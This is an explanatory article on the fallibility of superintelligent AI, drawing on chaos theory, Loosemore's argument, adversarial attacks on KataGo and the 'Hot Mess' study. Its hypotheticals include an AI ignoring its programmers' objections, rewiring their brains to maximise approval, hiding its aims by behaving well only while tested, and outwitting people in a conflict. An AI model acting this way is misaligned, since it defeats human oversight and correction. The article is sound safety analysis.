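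The argument's first step leaves out teachers, records and simulators, which often give a learner the information that its own failures would have revealed. Existing data may even contain the know-how for many things nobody has done. Engineers who design a bridge longer than any before it rely on mechanics and tests of steel samples, and they expect the bridge to stand at the first attempt. Defenders of the argument answer that this knowledge originally came from somebody's practice, and that nobody has such knowledge about something radically new. This may be true, but many new projects combine familiar parts.

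The second step holds when only a real attempt can supply the missing information. In other cases, the learner can make its mistakes in rehearsal, where they do little harm.

The third step is almost certainly right, since some problems need more computation than any machine could perform. But a system does not have to attempt the hardest problems, and a dangerous plan may be well within its abilities. One critic of the argument imagines a problem that a person could solve reliably with 1,000 years to think and 100 simultaneous attempts, only one of which has to work. A system with that many attempts could fail at nearly all of them and still be almost certain to succeed, like the theorem-proving model described earlier.

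The fourth step depends on how much structure the new task shares with the old ones. Some people expect a superintelligence to generalise so well that its mistakes would almost disappear, because it would learn by building simulations. For example, a model that predicted the motion of a million identical particles by describing each one separately would have at least a million numbers to learn from data. A simulation that applied one law to all the particles might have only a few, so it would need much less data and would also work for arrangements nobody has observed. The system could then use simulated atoms to build a simpler model of molecules, use that to model cells, and continue up to people and societies.

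The idea is strongest near the bottom of this ladder, where the parts are identical. Each simplification adds some error, which carries into later levels. If four successive models each overstated the same rate by 5%, the final figure would be about 22% too high. A simulation also can't include a cause that its designer doesn't know about, such as ice on the road. Even those who expect mistakes to nearly vanish make an exception for predicting a still smarter AI, because simulating one accurately would amount to building it.

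The conclusion in the fifth step should therefore be limited to a system that keeps taking on tasks at the limit of its ability and has no way to rehearse them. Such a system will fail at some of them. A cautious system could decline these tasks or ask for help. A defender of the argument expects some of this caution and suggests that a superintelligence might become reluctant to do what people ask if it knew that some of its possible actions could destroy it.

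The argument also does not establish how often mistakes would happen. If one task in 1,000 fell in the incompetence gap and the system failed at half of those, its overall error rate would be 0.05%.

### What chaos puts out of reach

A second argument is that chaos limits prediction, however powerful the intelligence making it. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, and every measurement leaves some uncertainty. A real intelligence therefore could not come close to the one the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, which could work out the whole past and future of the universe from its present state.

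Suppose the uncertainty about a system starts at a fraction u of the full range of possible outcomes and doubles every d days. A forecast becomes worthless after

d × log₂(1/u) days

If the uncertainty in a forecast starts at 0.1% and doubles every day, it reaches about 100% in 10 days. Measurements a million times more precise would extend the forecast only to about 30 days, because a million is roughly 2²⁰, which adds 20 daily doublings. Weather forecasting has a similar limit in practice, since after about 10 days simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from measuring everything exactly, so more intelligence cannot remove the limit.

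The argument is sound, but it rules out only a system whose choices never turn out badly. It leaves open the possibility of a system that always chooses as well as the evidence allows, even if some of those choices turn out badly, as when a walker sensibly leaves the umbrella at home and gets wet. The long-run statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course is not, although in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

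An agent can also achieve a result without a long forecast. In the example above, if it could measure the system every day and push it back on course, the uncertainty would double only once between corrections, from 0.1% to 0.2%. Good pinball players do something similar when they keep the ball where the flippers can control it. Repeated correction works only while the agent can keep intervening and nobody else pushes the system in another direction. Some results don't require predicting or controlling the system. For example, a roof can keep someone dry next month whatever the weather is.

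Chaos may also limit how well an AI could manipulate people. Individual neurons can behave chaotically, and if this makes some human behaviour unpredictable, precise long-term control of a person would be difficult. Researchers do not know whether the brain as a whole is chaotic. Even if it is, this might protect people only slightly, since they already manipulate one another without predicting exactly what the other will do.

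### An AI that knows it may be wrong

Other writers have used fallibility to argue that certain disasters are implausible. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) discusses an imagined superintelligence instructed to maximise human happiness. It decides to put everybody on a drip that keeps them blissful and ignores its programmers when they object.

Loosemore argues that this story depends on what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, under which the AI may hold uncertain beliefs but cannot consider that the reasoning behind its conclusions may have gone wrong. But a superintelligence would know that abstract concepts such as happiness have unclear boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it sometimes has to cut a search short, so the result depends on where it stopped. Loosemore concludes that a design combining this knowledge with the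 doctrine would contradict itself. He expects such an AI to notice the problem and redesign itself to weigh many considerations at once, as human minds do.

The usual answer is that the AI can admit it is fallible and still pursue the wrong goal. When the programmers object, it may believe them and conclude that they never wanted the drip. But if its goal refers only to a certain state of brain chemistry, this belief gives it no reason to stop. It could also recheck its calculations and find them correct. The programmers would consider the drip a mistake, but it meets the standard built into the system.

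The charge of contradiction fails because accurate beliefs do not guarantee a good goal. Loosemore's point would hold if the AI's goal were to do what its programmers meant. Their objection would then be strong evidence that it had misunderstood them, and a system aware of its own fallibility would stop.

Such a goal is hard to write down. Loosemore quotes a warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore finds this odd, since an AI that has to check with its programmers before acting would have to ask before rewiring them. His objection is fair if the duty to check constrains every action, but not if approval is just another quantity to maximise.

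Defenders of Loosemore's view can also reply that an AI this rigid would never become capable enough to be dangerous, because it would make absurd plans throughout its development. But a system that ignores only objections to its goal could still learn from its failed predictions, so the flaw need not limit its other abilities.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak play

A program can play the board game Go far above human level and still make predictable mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program, and these won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. The attacking programs won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, although they did not play Go well themselves. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. The method also worked against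 other superhuman programs that the attacking programs had not trained against.

Most of the successful attacks use groups of stones that form a loop, which KataGo misjudges. People can easily explain the danger to a novice, so it seemed likely that a superhuman program could learn to avoid it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences.

In the first defence, which began in December 2022, KataGo's developers started some of its training games from positions like those in the attack. The original attacker never beat the improved program, but after the researchers trained the attacker further, it won 92% of games. This training took only 8% as much computation as the defence.

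For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this over nine rounds. The final version beat nearly all the earlier attackers, but new ones could still beat it. For the third defence, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, and the same kind of attack worked again.

The table gives some of the win rates. The amount of search is the number of "visits", the steps KataGo takes through possible continuations before each move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level from about 64 visits.

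| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, against a new type of attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, against a loop attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, against a later loop attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |

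By Arbital's definition, these programs are not efficient relative to anyone who knows the trick, because that person can predict which positions KataGo will misjudge and use this to win. The same program still looks efficient to an ordinary player who doesn't know the trick.

The results are also evidence that great skill does not automatically remove predictable errors. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training is partly responsible, because it learned mainly by playing against itself and so rarely faced opponents that played differently. More search made it harder to beat but still left it vulnerable. Even when its training included many examples of the danger, it learned to recognise those examples but not the pattern they shared.

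A superintelligence might do better. Unlike KataGo, a more general system might be able to read a paper about its own weakness, work out the general principle and change how it plays. The attackers also had an advantage that a real opponent might lack, since they could play unlimited games against a copy of KataGo that didn't learn from its defeats. The win rates don't measure how often KataGo errs in ordinary games, because its normal opponents rarely create such positions.

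### Consistent errors and erratic ones

A system's errors may also be erratic, so that it fails differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to find out which kind of failure becomes more common as models grow more capable and tasks get longer. They had each model answer the same question at least 30 times in most experiments, and split its error into two parts:

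error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from run to run. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model fails the same way every time and close to 1 if its failures are almost entirely erratic.

In the programming tasks, the researchers scored each solution by which tests it passed. If there is only one test and the model passes it with probability p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p), and the total error is 1 − p. Error incoherence is therefore p.

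| Chance of passing the test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

The measure describes the type of error, not its amount, so a model that almost never fails can have a very high score. Both agents described earlier succeeded 60% of the time, but agent A always failed at the same tasks and would score 0, while agent B was equally unreliable on every task and would score 0.6.

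The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Its clearest finding was that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Because harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more erratic, although both groups were about equally accurate.

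As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but stayed about as erratic, or became more so, on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

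Averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers but leaves bias unchanged. For the 60% case in the table, averaging eight attempts would cut the variance from 0.24 to 0.03 and the total error from 0.40 to 0.19. Averaging is of little use when a system acts in the real world and cannot start over.

In a summary of their work, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about systems that consistently pursue a badly chosen training goal.

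### How far the hot-mess result reaches

The finding about length has held up better than the conclusions about superintelligence. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, accepts that the study could have reported that finding fairly, but objects that its measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. By that measure, a superintelligence that almost never failed would count as highly incoherent if its variance were tiny and its bias even smaller. He also argues that we can't infer from a small network's inability to follow a procedure whether a powerful AI would have the wrong goals.

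Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, apologised for sloppy wording in the summary and revised it, but he defended the paper. He says two of its three comparisons show a positive link between intelligence and erratic errors. However, those two are the experiment with small networks and a survey that asked people to rank AI models, people, animals and organisations by intelligence and coherence. The third comparison, which used actual language models, gave mixed results.

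They also disagree about an AI that hides its aims. Sohl-Dickstein points out that such a system would consistently cause an outcome its developers did not want, so its failures would count as bias. RobertM replies that the system would behave well while researchers were measuring it, so the bias would appear only after the tests had ended.

Variation in behaviour is not always a fault, since acting at random can be the best defence against an opponent. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player would act differently from game to game, so a measure that counted this variation as error would underrate the player's skill.

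*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the comparison of long and short attempts, suggesting that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers seem plausible than a short one. The pattern might then come from the questions rather than the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes tests to separate the causes of failure. If a model behaves correctly when someone repeats the key information just before a decision, it had lost track of that information during the task. If it behaves correctly when someone prompts it to ask for more information, it had failed to look for it. Only failures that persist in both tests would suggest that its values are wrong. The essay predicts that losing track is the most common cause, but reports no tests.

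The models were among the strongest available in the summer of 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Sohl-Dickstein argues that measured trends predict future systems better than thought experiments do, and he may be right. But the trend with model size is inconsistent even within his own study, so it is a weak basis for predicting how a superintelligence would fail.

The study also does not test efficiency. If an agent gave the same wrong estimate of the number of atoms in a star in 100 runs, its error would be pure bias by the study's measure. The agent could still be efficient, as long as nobody could have known beforehand that the estimate was wrong.

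### Three conclusions about safety

People who agree that a superintelligence would be fallible draw very different conclusions from it.

Some people find it reassuring that a far more capable AI might still make mistakes, because a dangerous AI could make one that people notice in time to stop it. For this to work, the mistake has to be visible, happen before the damage is irreversible, and be one the AI did not plan for. Ordinary development makes visible mistakes less likely, because developers fix the flaws they can detect. Suppose an AI has 100 serious flaws, of which people can detect 90. If developers repair all 90, the system becomes much safer, but they can't detect any of the 10 that remain. A long period without trouble might also make people less careful.

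Others see fallibility as a danger in itself. An AI working on physics beyond human understanding might accidentally cause a catastrophe. More capable systems may fail less often but do more damage with each failure. If failures became ten times rarer but each did 100 times as much harm, the expected harm would rise tenfold. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* is more concerned about ordinary blunders by present-day agents that businesses adopt in haste. It warns that many small failures could together overwhelm a society's ability to deal with them.

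Being fallible would have little bearing on whether a far more capable AI won a conflict with people. The mathematician Andrew Wiles made an error in his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but such errors do not help chimpanzees against humans. People make them on problems that chimpanzees cannot attempt, and can still be reliable at everything a conflict with chimpanzees would require. A superintelligence might likewise make mistakes in new physics but rarely fail to outwit people.

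The Go results show that this comparison has limits, because much weaker players beat a superhuman opponent once they knew its flaw. But they learned the flaw from programs that had played a huge number of practice games against an unchanging opponent. People in a real conflict with a superintelligence could not count on having a copy to practise against or on getting a second attempt.
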